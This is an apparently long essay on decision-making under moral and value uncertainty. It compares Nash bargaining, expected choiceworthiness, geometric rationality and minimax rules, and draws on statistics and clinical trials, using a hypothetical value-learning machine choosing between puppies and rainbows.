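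Kaczmarek and colleagues make a better case for bargaining, using the example of Jane, who is giving away her savings. She is torn between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create anyone. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or malaria nets. Under each theory, spending everything on its favoured programme scores 10, on the opposite programme −10, and on nets 3. If Jane gives the two theories equal credence, splitting the money equally between their favoured programmes scores zero under both, because the effects cancel out. Nets score 3 under both, so the bargain is to spend everything on nets.

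At even credences, the average also favours nets. But if Jane is 70% confident in total utilitarianism and the two theories' scores are comparable, spending everything on fertility averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, compared with 3 for nets. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' version of the bargain, each theory starts with a share of the money equal to Jane's credence in it, and the parties make only deals that benefit both. From that starting point, the Nash formula puts about two-thirds of her savings into nets and the rest into fertility. This scores higher on both theories than a 70–30 split between two programmes that work against each other.

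Bargaining also limits the influence of improbable theories with enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but knows that there are about 10¹⁹ of them. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she devotes almost all her time and money to them. If she instead divided a budget by James's version of the bargain, a one-in-a-million credence that insects can suffer would give insects a millionth of it. The protection is incomplete, because some disagreement points put an improbable theory in a strong bargaining position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether Heiyau is making a mistake by devoting so much to insects.

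The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, one that puts the theories on a common scale by equalising the spread of their scores. It gave fanaticism of Heiyau's kind as the most plausible reason to disagree. The journal version, published in 2024, calls it an open question which approach is better.

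Neither version deals with nosy hypotheses, but we can apply the rule to the puppies case, again using the worst available outcome under each hypothesis as the disagreement point. When both hypotheses are fully nosy, the machine divides the combined output of the two worlds in proportion to its prior. At even odds, that means one universe's worth of puppies and one of rainbows, which the learning policy provides. If the prior for puppies is 10%, the machine makes puppies with a tenth of the combined output, or a fifth of one universe. Even if it makes all of them in the puppy world, four-fifths of that world will be rainbows, however clear the evidence. This is better for the people there than a universe with no puppies, but the prior still limits how many puppies they can get.

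### One bargain or many

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection concerns Jenny, who has two unrelated choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has a credence of 0.5 in each of utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell lists the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

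| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny holds a separate bargain for each choice, she cannot trade a concession on one for a concession on the other, so she tosses a fair coin both times. On average, this scores zero under both theories. If she bargains over both choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. This scores 9 under both theories because she follows each theory on the choice where it assigns higher stakes.

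A single bargain over a whole plan produces a Pareto-optimal plan, so some prior would recommend the same one. Critch and Russell proved this for plans with many steps. When the parties share beliefs about facts, a plan is Pareto-optimal exactly when one fixed set of weights justifies every step. In Jenny's case, any weight on utilitarianism between 5% and 95% justifies the plan, including the 50% she believes. The trustee's 60–40 split is optimal only with equal weights, because the weight on each hypothesis is proportional to its credence divided by its gain, and 0.6/60 equals 0.4/40.

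So over a single bargain, nobody could tell from the trustee's choice whether she had honest credences and a fair rule, or a 50–50 prior and a fair way of breaking ties. The two views differ in what they call a belief, which matters if someone asks her how likely it is that the founder wanted the library. With the fair rule, she can honestly answer "60%".

Jenny's two coin tosses are not the best plan under any prior that gives some weight to both theories, because another plan is better on each theory. An agent that keeps its honest credences and bargains separately over each choice therefore behaves differently from an agent with a bargained prior, and does worse.

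Nobody can plan a whole life in advance, so a person can't strike a single bargain over all their choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that any smaller bargain would be arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem if every theory treats the issues as independent, because it then gives the same answers whether the choices are made separately or together. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a bargain should cover all the plans an agent is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both her choices together, but not on everything she will do until she dies. An ideal updateless agent can decide on a complete policy, so by the same principle it should strike one bargain over everything.

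The agent also has to keep to the deal. Suppose Jenny has let the two people die and now starts a new bargain over the money. Her earlier concession no longer counts, so she tosses a coin. The utilitarian score then averages −0.5, which is worse than if she had never made the larger bargain.

Charities have the same problem when they divide their money between worldviews, such as one that puts global health first and one that puts preventing catastrophes first. Staff who think the next decade will decide how AI turns out might borrow from the health budget and promise to repay it later. By then, a new threat may seem more urgent to them than the debt. A single funder that controls both budgets can enforce repayment, but separate donors may find it hard. If the staff also disagree about facts, they can bet, for instance by agreeing that the health budget gets extra money if AI progress is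 slow. Fixed weights can't always describe such a bet, for the same reason they couldn't describe Alice and Bob's bet on the colour of the cake.

### Geometric rationality

Garrabrant's theory of geometric rationality builds bargaining into an agent's preferences. For each of its goals, the agent calculates an option's expected utility and raises it to the power of that goal's weight. It then multiplies the results together to get a geometric mean.

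Garrabrant gives the example of a person who is two-thirds committed to saving the world and one-third to playing video games. At first, this person decides never to play because two-thirds is more than one-third. A bargain over how to divide their time instead gives two-thirds of it to saving the world and one-third to games.

Suppose there are five kinds of world, numbered 1 to 5, and work does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on. If the person strikes a single bargain between the two goals across all five worlds, they spend all their time playing in worlds 1 and 2 and all their time working in the other three. Garrabrant thinks this is unfair to the wish to play. Someone may care about saving every world, but they usually want to play in the world they are in, and playing in world 1 doesn't satisfy that wish for a person in world 5.

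Garrabrant therefore splits the wish to play into five parties, one for each world, and gives each a weight of 1/15. The goal of saving the world remains a single party with a weight of 2/3. The person now spends no time working in world 1, and 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of the time working in worlds 2 to 5 respectively. Even in world 5, where work does the most good, the person plays for a fifth of the time.

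Splitting parties this way could also help with the complaint that Demski's bargain may leave people with nothing they value in their own world. If some of people's values concern only their own world, those values could be a separate party. The trade that left the rainbow world without rainbows would put this party below its disagreement point, so the machine could not make that trade.

Geometric rationality violates independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms about an agent's preferences between lotteries. Independence, which Garrabrant rejects, requires an agent that prefers A to B to also prefer "C with probability p, otherwise A" to "C with probability p, otherwise B". An agent that satisfies all the axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

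Garrabrant's counterexample is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, and they will move there if he gets it. Suppose the couple ranks its options by the product of their two values, and the cities are worth the following to them.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
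| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| California at 80%, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California at 80%, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta when those are the only options. When California is also an option, it prefers Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already does so well on average that the fallback should favor Alice.

If the job falls through, someone could try to exploit the couple by charging them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they chose Atlanta as part of a policy and still count the worlds where Bob got the job. Their updatelessness protects them, since a couple that reconsidered the two cities from scratch would pay.

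Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's rule breaks independence too. If the trustee had to give the whole sum to one cause, she would strictly prefer a weighted coin toss to either gift, which no agent satisfying the axioms would do. They don't count this as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to maximising expected choiceworthiness must break at least one axiom.

Demski says that Geometric UDT satisfies the axioms, because the agent ends up maximising expected utility under one fixed prior. Suppose Alice and Bob bargained once over all their options, with zero as the disagreement point for both. Weights inversely proportional to their gains would give Alice about 79% and Bob 21%. With those weights, Atlanta beats Boston whether or not California is available, as independence requires. But a bargain over Atlanta and Boston alone would give Alice 60% and Bob 40%, and Boston would win.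 Demski's claim therefore holds for an agent that bargains once and keeps the result. An agent that bargained again whenever its options changed would show the same pattern as Garrabrant's couple.

### Choosing by the worst case

A more cautious agent might keep a set of priors instead of settling on a single credence. It finds each policy's lowest expected utility under any of those priors, then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. Infra-Bayesianism builds a theory of learning on a similar rule. Economists call uncertainty that an agent can't reduce to one probability Knightian. In the discussion under *Geometric UDT*, Demski mentions Knightian uncertainty about values as one way to justify putting a guarantee ahead of the highest expected utility, but does not rely on it.

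If the trustee can say only that her credence in the library is between 0.4 and 0.7, giving the library everything may be worth as little as 40. An even split is worth 50 under every prior in that range, and no other division guarantees as much. If the range is instead 0.55 to 0.7, she gives the library everything, because that is worth at least 55.

In the nosy puppies case, suppose the machine's prior for puppies is anywhere from 40% to 60%. Over that range, rainbows in both worlds may be worth as little as 80 and puppies in both as little as 72, while the learning policy is worth at least 94. The machine can raise that minimum to about 94.7 by also turning 5% of the rainbow world over to puppies. The score is then the same under both hypotheses, so it doesn't depend on the prior. This policy is optimal only under the bargained prior of about 52.6% on puppies, where it ties with other policies.

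The range has to include that figure. If it runs only from 40% to 50%, rainbows in both worlds are worth at least 100, and the machine makes them. A machine that is sure of its 50–50 credence also makes rainbows. An agent can't honestly widen its range just to get a guarantee, any more than it can change its credence for that reason.

The worst-case rule also depends on the units of utility, which don't affect a Nash bargain. Suppose the machine allows every prior from 0% to 100%, and rainbows are worth ten times as much as before. A small number of rainbows now gives the rainbow hypothesis as much utility as the puppy hypothesis, so the machine fills the puppy world and more than four-fifths of the rainbow world with puppies.

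## Whether a guarantee can justify a lower expectation

In the discussion under *Geometric UDT*, Demski's main answer to people who would just make rainbows was that they insist on maximising their own estimate of expected utility even when they can prove that another option is better by their true values, "whatever they are". This answer does not rely on a range of priors. Demski called it somewhat frequentist. Frequentist statisticians assume that an unknown quantity, such as the share of voters who support a party, has a true value, and they look for methods that work well whatever that value is. Demski treats people's true values in the same way. If the argument works, it does not depend on the builders' credences, so it no longer matters that the bargain scores lower by them.

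### What the bargain beats

The claim holds when the bargain is compared with updating. In the three-policy case, the bargain yields 600 and updating yields 200 if rainbows are the true value, and they yield 150 and 50 if puppies are, so builders choosing between these two machines don't need credences about which value is true.

The claim fails against the honest policy of rainbows in both worlds, which scores 0 if puppies are the true value but 800 if rainbows are. Which policy is better depends on the true values, which the builders don't know.

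No other bargain could avoid this. Suppose some policy scored at least as well as the honest one under every hypothesis, and better under at least one. If the builders gave every hypothesis some credence, that policy would also have a higher average score, and the honest machine would have chosen it. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) uses the same reasoning for statistical estimates. If one method of estimation has the best average performance under some prior, and no other method ties with it, then no other method can do at least as well for every possible value of the unknown quantity.

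The bargain therefore guarantees only a score at least as high as the updateful machine's. It lowers the expected score by 25 units out of 400, because it brings a 50% chance of losing 200 and a 50% chance of gaining 150.

Guaranteeing only the floor would lower the expectation less. The machine could fill a third of the rainbow world with puppies and make rainbows everywhere else. That would produce 50 puppies, as good as updating if puppies are the true value, and score about 733 if rainbows are. The average is about 392, so the floor lowers the expectation by only about 8 units. The other 17 or so are lost by raising the score under the puppy hypothesis from 50 to 150. To justify that further loss, the builders need a reason to want a fair split as well as a guarantee.

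### A prior that nobody believes

Statisticians have long used priors for the guarantees they provide. Suppose a statistician tosses a coin n times, sees X heads, and has to estimate the coin's bias, θ, its probability of landing heads. The obvious estimate is the frequency of heads, X/n. Its expected squared error is θ(1 − θ)/n, which is largest when the coin is fair. With 100 tosses, the worst case is 1/400.

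Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, proposed choosing the method with the smallest worst case, called the minimax method. Hoff explains how to find it by imagining a game in which an adversary picks a prior for the coin's bias and the statistician picks the estimate with the lowest average error under that prior. The adversary's best choice is the least favourable prior, which makes this lowest average error as high as possible.

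For the coin, one such prior is a distribution called Beta(√n/2, √n/2). Using it has the same effect as adding √n imaginary tosses to the real ones, half of them heads, so the estimate becomes

(X + √n/2) / (n + √n).

With 100 tosses, the statistician adds five heads and five tails. If she sees 70 heads, she estimates 75/110, or about 68%.

The imaginary tosses pull every estimate towards one half, which adds a systematic error unless the coin is fair, but they also reduce the error due to chance. Together, the two come to

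[nθ(1 − θ) + n(½ − θ)²] / (n + √n)².

The terms containing θ cancel, which leaves 1/[4(1 + √n)²]. With 100 tosses, the expected error is 1/484 for every possible bias. No method has a lower worst-case error, because every method's average error under the Beta prior is at least 1/484, and a method's worst case can't be lower than its average.

Nobody needs to believe this prior, and believing it would be odd, because it depends on the number of tosses. For 10,000 tosses, it is equivalent to 50 imaginary heads and 50 imaginary tails. A person's opinion of a coin shouldn't change because somebody plans to toss it more often. A bargained prior is odd in the same way, since its weights on the hypotheses can change when the agent's options do.

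The precedent helps Demski less than it seems to, because the minimax estimate has a poor reputation even among people who understand its guarantee. With 100 tosses, it has a smaller expected error than the raw frequency only if the true bias is between about 0.29 and 0.71. At a bias of 0.9, its expected error is more than twice that of the raw frequency. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, considered 100,000 tosses. The raw frequency's worst-case expected error is then only 0.64% larger, and it does better than the minimax estimate whenever the bias is more than about 0.04 from one half. Savage argued that most people would prefer the raw frequency because they don't think the bias is likely to be that close to one half. He concluded that the minimax rule is at best a rule of thumb. The defence of the honest prior rests on the same point, that the worth of a guarantee depends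 on how probable one thinks the cases it covers are.

With coins, but not with nosy values, the loss from choosing a guarantee also shrinks as evidence accumulates. With more tosses, both estimates approach the truth, so a statistician who chose the wrong one eventually loses very little. In the three-policy case, the machine gives up 25 units by acting on the bargain, however much it observes.

Some guarantees make an agent ignore evidence, which is Demski's objection to the honest prior. Savage's example is a man with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it loses him 1 unit. Using it gains him 1 if it is sound and loses him 10 if it is defective. If he wants the best worst case, he replaces the ladder however many tests it passes, unless the tests can't be wrong. Savage's remedy was to measure how far each choice falls short of the best choice for the ladder's actual condition. Replacing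 the ladder falls short by 2 if it is sound, and using it falls short by 9 if it is defective. Trusting a test that errs 1% of the time keeps the man's expected shortfall to 0.09 or less, whatever the ladder's condition, so he trusts it. Demski's floor avoids the ladder problem in a similar way, because a machine that uses the evidence sets the floor.

### Sceptical priors in clinical trials

Medical researchers sometimes use a sceptical prior, under which a large benefit from a new treatment is unlikely. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* describes constructing one by allowing only a small chance, say 5%, that the effect is as large as the one the researchers designed their trial to detect.

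Suppose the researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point improvement in symptoms, and early results show that improvement with a standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) of five points. If they start with no opinion about the size of the effect, the probability that the treatment helps is now about 97.7%, just enough to stop the trial early if their threshold is 97.5%. With a bell-shaped sceptical prior centred on no effect, the probability is about 94%, so the trial continues. If the improvement is still ten points when they have four times as many patients, the standard error is half as large, and the probability is above 99.9% even with the sceptical prior.

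The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, describes two uses of sceptical priors. The first is honest, because researchers have good reason to doubt a drug when several closely related ones have failed. The second is to limit false positives in trials that allow early stopping, where a sceptical prior offsets lucky early results. Researchers can use the prior this way even if they are hopeful about the drug. The FDA adds that sceptical priors have not been standard practice in drug development.

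According to the same guidance, researchers can take a trial's result at face value if the prior accurately summarises what they believed beforehand. A 98% probability that the drug works then leaves a 2% probability that it doesn't. If they instead chose the prior to keep false positives below 2.5%, they have a guarantee about the procedure's error rate, but they can't read the 98% as their confidence that this drug works.

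### Who the guarantee is for

Researchers accept these costs partly because they have to persuade other people. According to *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a completed trial should have enough data to convince both pessimists with sceptical priors and optimists with enthusiastic ones. *Bayesian analysis of a mastitis control plan*, which concerns a disease of dairy cows, likewise says that if many vets doubt that a plan works, researchers need a trial large enough to change their minds.

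Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, model this as a compromise. The experimenter maximises

λ × (expected result by her own prior) + (1 − λ) × (expected result by the least favourable prior in her audience),

where λ is a number from 0 to 1. If λ is 1, she ignores the audience and simply maximises expected utility. She then never has a positive reason to assign patients to treatments at random, because some fixed assignment is always at least as good by her own prior. Randomised trials make sense for drug companies, which have to satisfy regulators. The head of a private firm testing a new production method on a few cases may do better to choose the cases that look most informative.

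In the three-policy case, if one member of the audience is certain of rainbows and another is certain of puppies, the formula gives the honest policy a score of 400λ and the bargain a score of 375λ + 150(1 − λ). The bargain scores higher than the honest policy when λ is below 6/7, or about 86%, and it is the best of all policies when λ is also above about 15%. Builders who don't care about the audience at all should make rainbows, but they need to care only a little to prefer the bargain. These limits would move if the units of utility changed.

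When members of an audience have different beliefs, the right prior to use can even be one that none of them holds. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) studies experts who want the same results but have different priors about what will work. The experts choose a treatment by Nash bargaining, with the existing treatment as the disagreement point. They agree on the plan that is best under a weighted average of their priors. As with value hypotheses, each expert's weight is inversely proportional to their expected gain.

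Suppose treatment A gains 10 if theory A is right and loses 20 if theory B is right, and treatment B does the reverse. Alice is 80% sure of theory A, and Bob is 80% sure of theory B. They can run a trial that will point to the correct theory five times out of six. If they bargain before the trial, the compromise prior is 50–50, and they agree to use whichever treatment the trial supports. Whichever theory is right, this plan is worth

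5/6 × 10 − 1/6 × 20 = 5.

Alice would rather use treatment A if the trial supports it and otherwise change nothing. That plan is worth 6 by her prior but −1 by Bob's, so he would veto it. Like the builders in the three-policy case, Alice gives up a little expected value for a compromise that does well on either theory.

If Alice and Bob put off the bargain until after the trial, they gain nothing. Suppose the trial supports theory A. Bob's credence in it rises from 20% to about 56%, but he needs 67% to prefer treatment A to no change. Treatment B now looks bad to both of them, so the existing treatment stays. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove more generally that, with two theories and under certain technical conditions, bargaining after seeing the data is worse, on either theory, than some plan the experts could have made beforehand.

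Suppose instead that a single doctor consults Alice and Bob, and thinks there is a 90% chance that Alice's opinion is the one to trust. Her credence in theory A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. At that credence, Alice's plan is best, with an expected value of 5.3, compared with 5 for the compromise. Bob has no veto over her decision, so she has no reason to give him an equal say. If an agent's value hypotheses are just possibilities it has assigned credences to, they are like the opinions this doctor is weighing, because none of them can block the agent's decision.

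### Builders who doubt themselves

The best reply is that people who build a machine without knowing their own values are less like the doctor than they seem. Banerjee and colleagues note that the audience in their model can stand for the decision-maker's own self-doubt. *A Model of Scientific Communication* (Andrews and Shapiro 2021) describes an analyst reporting to people with different priors, but its model also fits an analyst reporting to one person who has information the analyst lacks. The different priors are then the opinions this person might have. Demski's builders could think of their later selves as that person. They give even odds to valuing puppies or rainbows when they choose the machine, but they will judge it once they know which they value.

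That isn't enough by itself to justify the bargain. The builders' honest prior already gives a weight of one half to the possibility that they may turn out to value puppies. If they really are 50% confident, they have taken their later selves into account, and the 25 units are simply a loss. The reply has more force if they have no confidence in the 50% itself, because the loss is calculated from that figure, while the guarantee of doing at least as well as updating holds without it.

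The builders may also have a real audience. Andrews and Shapiro distinguish between reporting a finding, which leaves readers free to act on their own views, and making one decision for everybody, as a government committee does when it chooses which treatment to pay for. A machine that fills the universe makes the second kind of decision. If people disagree about what is valuable, the builders are in the same position as Alice and Bob, even if they are sure of their own prior.

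Savage warned about deals of this kind. In his example, Peter is certain that 55% of voters support a measure, and Paul is certain that 55% oppose it. They must place a joint bet on the result, and they agree to follow the majority in a sample of 1,001 ballots. Each thinks there is less than one chance in a thousand that the sample will mislead them, so both are happy with the plan. But the sample changes neither man's mind, and afterwards one of them will feel that they lost the bet through a freak accident. The statistician Bruno de Finetti pointed out that if each thought himself much the better tennis player, they could just as well have settled the matter by a game of tennis. Both would have been satisfied in advance, even though their choice of bet would have had nothing to do with the voters.

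Savage thought the problem was worse when nobody had consulted the parties, because people won't abide by disappointing contracts they "might have made but didn't". The people who live with the machine are in that position if the bargain turns out badly for them. They are also in that position under the honest prior, which commits them to a bet somebody else placed on their values.

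## What a probability over values measures

An agent that bets on people's values needs two numbers for each hypothesis, its probability and the size of its utilities. The agent's choices depend only on the product of the two. In the nosy puppies case, a machine that gives each hypothesis a 50% probability makes rainbows because 0.5 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 90. A machine that gave the puppy hypothesis only a 10% probability, but gave a universe of puppies a utility of 810, would always make the same choices, because 0.9 × 100 and 0.1 × 810 are also in the ratio 10 to 9.

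Rescaling can also turn the bargained prior into the honest one. The bargained weights, 9/19 on rainbows and 10/19 on puppies, make the four policies tie, but so would a 50–50 prior if a universe of puppies were worth 100 instead of 90. A builder accused of acting on a prior she doesn't believe can therefore answer that she believes 50–50 and that her accuser has the utilities wrong. To show that she is pretending, the accuser needs an independent way to tell that a universe of puppies is worth 90.

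### Why choices do not reveal beliefs

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Savage and others hoped to work out people's beliefs from the bets they accept. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains that Savage's method yields a single probability for each event only if we assume that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. Without that assumption, almost any probabilities fit the same choices, because we can multiply an event's probability by some factor and divide the utility of every prize in that event by the same factor.

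Baccelli takes a two-currency example from a 1990 paper by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. Suppose a euro will be worth $1 if the government wins an election and $2 if the opposition wins. A woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if the government wins and one that pays $100 if the opposition wins. Her choices fit two accounts of what she believes. If a dollar is worth the same to her whoever wins, she thinks the two results equally likely. If instead a euro is worth the same to her whoever wins, she must think the opposition twice as likely to win, because she is indifferent between €100 if the government wins and €50 if the opposition wins.

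Financial traders use this freedom. According to *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, they often model products as if losing money were more likely than it is, because this makes the mathematics easier.

We can't assume that a prize is worth the same under each value hypothesis, because the hypotheses differ in what they make things worth. Watching the machine learn doesn't help us tell whether it started with 50% and 90 or with 10% and 810 either. A given observation multiplies the odds on puppies by the same factor in both cases, so the two machines keep making the same choices.

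Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, extends the exchange between probability and utility by drawing each event as an arrow. The arrow's horizontal length is the event's probability, and its vertical length is the probability times the expected utility, so its slope is the expected utility. Turning all the arrows by the same small angle keeps their slopes in the same order. In the example, a traveller who is equally likely to be in either of two worlds must take a left or a right path. Left is worth 1 in the first world and −0.5 in the second, while right is worth −1 and 0.5. After a 30-degree turn, left is still the better choice, but the probability of being in the second world, given that the traveller goes left, is now about 75%.

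A commenter doubted that this makes belief and value inseparable, and preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived probability from conditions on consistent belief and introduced choices only later. *Realism and representations in decision theory* supports the doubt by arguing that two accounts of an agent can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

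### A prize that keeps its worth

An easy way to find out the trustee's credence is to offer her a ticket that pays her personally $100 if the founder wanted the library. Her own money is worth the same to her whatever the founder wanted, so she will pay up to $60 for the ticket.

Everything the machine wants depends on which value hypothesis is true, so it can't win a prize that is sure to keep its worth. Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, describes the same problem for bets on hyperinflation, since ten dollars won during hyperinflation buys very little. Matolcsi suggests making the prize a new happy planet, far away and unaffected by anything on Earth, but finds that even this fails for very abstract questions, such as whether we live in a simulation. It also fails for value hypotheses, because they can disagree about how much a happy planet is worth. If both hypotheses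 gave some value to gardens, the machine could bet gardens, but its builders would first have to decide that a garden is worth the same under both.

Another way to separate an agent's utilities from its beliefs is to let it influence the event. The effort someone would put into making rain slightly more likely depends on how much better off rain would leave them, not on how likely it already was, so it reveals their utilities separately. When the uncertainty is about human values, this would mean letting the machine influence those values, which is the power its builders least want it to have. Baccelli argues, against the usual view, that choices can reveal beliefs without such influence, and that the problem of separating beliefs from utilities is less serious for agents who don't maximise expected utility.

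Similarly, if we know that the trustee divides the money by the fair decision rule, the $60 she gives the library shows that her credence is 0.6, even if she counts each hospital dollar as two units.

The simplest way to measure the builders' probability is to ask them, and they can answer "50%". Economists who want to infer everything from choices avoid this method. The builders' answer is about something the machine will find out in three seconds, and if they made many such estimates, we could check how often they were right. But nothing the machine sees in those three seconds will show whether a universe of puppies is worth 90 or 100. If the honest prior has a problem, it is therefore in the scale used to measure value rather than in the credence.

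### Comparing stakes across moral theories

Moral philosophers who want to average over theories also need a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who can save five people by killing one. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism and to a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. To average the two, she has to know whether saving a net four lives matters more under utilitarianism than breaking the prohibition matters under the other theory. It is hard to see what could make either answer correct, especially since at least one of the theories is false.

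Sometimes the theories have enough in common to determine how their units of value compare. Suppose someone is certain that welfare has value and unsure whether beauty does. It is natural to count a unit of welfare the same whether or not beauty has value, and we can then measure the possible value of beauty in units of welfare. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, proposes comparing theories only within classes that share principles strong enough to support the comparison. Gardens could provide a common unit for the machine, but puppies and rainbows alone give it no basis for comparison.

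Some philosophers think that every moral theory measures acts on one universal scale. One theory could then be an amplified copy of another, ranking every act the same way but assigning values ten times as large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that two such theories may not really be rivals, and that no evidence could favour one of them. Suppose the machine's builders think that, if humans value rainbows, a universe of rainbows has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth 1,000. The average is 190 instead of 100, so a doubt that no observation could settle nearly doubles the rainbow hypothesis's influence on the machine.

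Ted Lockhart proposed giving the theories equal influence instead, by treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large under each. In the three-policy case, where the machine can make more of each thing in the other hypothesis's world, this means dividing the rainbow hypothesis's scores by 800 and the puppy hypothesis's by 200. At even odds, making rainbows in both worlds then averages 0.5 and the bargained trade averages 0.75, so an honest machine that used Lockhart's scale would carry out the trade.

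But Lockhart's scale depends on the options available at the time, so the exchange rate between two theories can change from one choice to the next. An agent that uses this scale can make a series of choices that is worse than another available series under every theory it takes seriously. Comparing the best and worst of all possible options would keep the scale fixed, but some theories set no limit on how good or bad things can be. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord instead equalise the variance of the theories' scores. Calculating the variance requires weighting infinitely many possible options, and no choice of weights is obviously better than the rest.

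If there is no correct scale for comparing value across hypotheses, the objection that the bargain does worse on average has no numerical basis. In the three-policy case, the bargain gives up 25 units out of 400 only if a rainbow is worth four times as much under one hypothesis as a puppy is under the other. The argument that Alice should act on her own credence in rain similarly depends on a dollar being worth the same to her whether or not it rains.

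### What a bargain without a common scale gives up

Nash bargaining does not need these comparisons. In the three-policy case, the gain is 400 under the rainbow hypothesis and 100 under the puppy hypothesis, and the bargained weights are 1/5 and 4/5. If the builders double every utility under the puppy hypothesis, its gain becomes 200 and the weights become 1/3 and 2/3. The puppy hypothesis now has twice the weight of the rainbow hypothesis instead of four times, which exactly offsets the doubling, so the machine makes the same things as before.

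Garrabrant uses two characters from *Sesame Street* to show what can go wrong when decisions depend on the size of each person's utilities. Cookie Monster gets an enormous amount of utility from every cookie, so anyone who adds up utilities will spend almost everything on cookies. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and his utility never rises above a tiny fraction of a unit, so anyone who tries to help whoever is worst off will spend almost everything on him. In a Nash bargain, neither gets any advantage from the size of his numbers.

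The problem is that the formula ignores real differences in stakes as well as made-up ones. Under the bargain, the person who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible eats it with 90% probability, and would do the same if the possible wrong were no worse than bad manners.

As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, a bargain can take account of how much more some choices matter than others within a theory, as it did in Jenny's case. But a theory on which everything matters more gets no extra influence.

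That is a loss only if some theories really have more at stake than others. Suppose the builders came to think that puppies would matter because they can suffer and enjoy things, while rainbows would matter only because they are pretty. Many people would then want to give the puppy hypothesis more weight than its probability alone would justify. In a Nash bargain, the builders could do this only by changing the exponents, and so misreporting their credences.

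### Equal chances as a form of fairness

Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that a moral judgement is the choice a person would make if they had an equal chance of being anyone the choice affects. Philosophers call this imagined person the impartial observer. Suppose a landlord is comparing two rules about repairs. The first is worth 6 to her and 2 to her tenant, and the second is worth 4 to her and 5 to the tenant. With an equal chance of being either person, she would expect 4 from the first rule and 4.5 from the second, so she judges the second better. She knows she is the landlord, so the probability of one half expresses her view that the tenant counts as much as she does, rather than a belief about who she is.

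Her answer still depends on the scale. If we double the landlord's utilities, the averages become 7 and 6.5, and the first rule wins. It also wins if we keep the original utilities and give her a two-thirds chance of being the landlord. Garrabrant describes a similar choice behind a veil of ignorance, where people forget who they are. He notes that the probabilities and the scales look like one problem because we multiply them together.

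But Garrabrant does not accept equal chances. Possible people, especially those who may never be born, exist to different extents, so the chance of being each person seems to Garrabrant more like an empirical question. The scale makes the bargain fair by giving everyone the same gain from it.

Equal treatment is harder to justify for value hypotheses than for people. A tenant exists whatever the landlord imagines, and can object to a rule that ignores tenants. If humans value rainbows, the hypothesis that they value puppies represents no one who could object to being ignored. Fairness can support equal weights if the hypotheses belong to different groups of people, but if they are only one person's guesses, an argument from fairness must explain why guesses should be treated fairly.

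### Credence, care or influence

A prior can also be read as a measure of how much the agent cares about each possible world, with all of those worlds being real. Wei Dai leaned towards this reading in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, after considering whether a prior measures belief about which possible world is real, belief about which of many real worlds one is in, or how real each world is. A prior held before any evidence has to be partly arbitrary, and arbitrariness is easier to accept in values than in beliefs. This reading also suits an updateless agent that pays Omega. The agent has seen tails and still gives heads a weight of one half, which is less strange as a measure of what it cares about than as a belief.

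A commenter objected that people could then choose to care only about worlds where everything goes their way. One reply was that people don't care like that. If someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real, you probably wouldn't spend all your money on lottery tickets, which suggests that you already care more about simple worlds. So an agent can't adopt a bargained prior as its caring measure, or as its belief, just because the result would be convenient.

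Demski told a questioner that in UDT probabilities feel more like a "caring measure". This is hard to reconcile with Demski's complaint that an honest prior can ignore the correct values, which holds only if the 50% is a credence about a fact. If 50–50 is instead how much the builders care about the two worlds, a machine that makes rainbows in both is doing what they want, and the evidence in the puppy world does not show that it has made a mistake.

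Defenders of the honest prior also need it to be a credence, and they need a common scale for the utilities. They could adopt the caring reading, which merges the credence and the scale into a single number, but then they could no longer say that a bargained prior misstates what the agent believes. Those who want the machine to learn its values need the prior to be a credence so that it changes with the evidence. If it measured caring instead, discovering that humans value puppies would be no reason, by itself, to care less about the rainbow world. The scale matters less to them, since it no longer affects the decision once the evidence is conclusive. The fair decision rule needs honest credences, which it turns into shares of influence, but no common scale.

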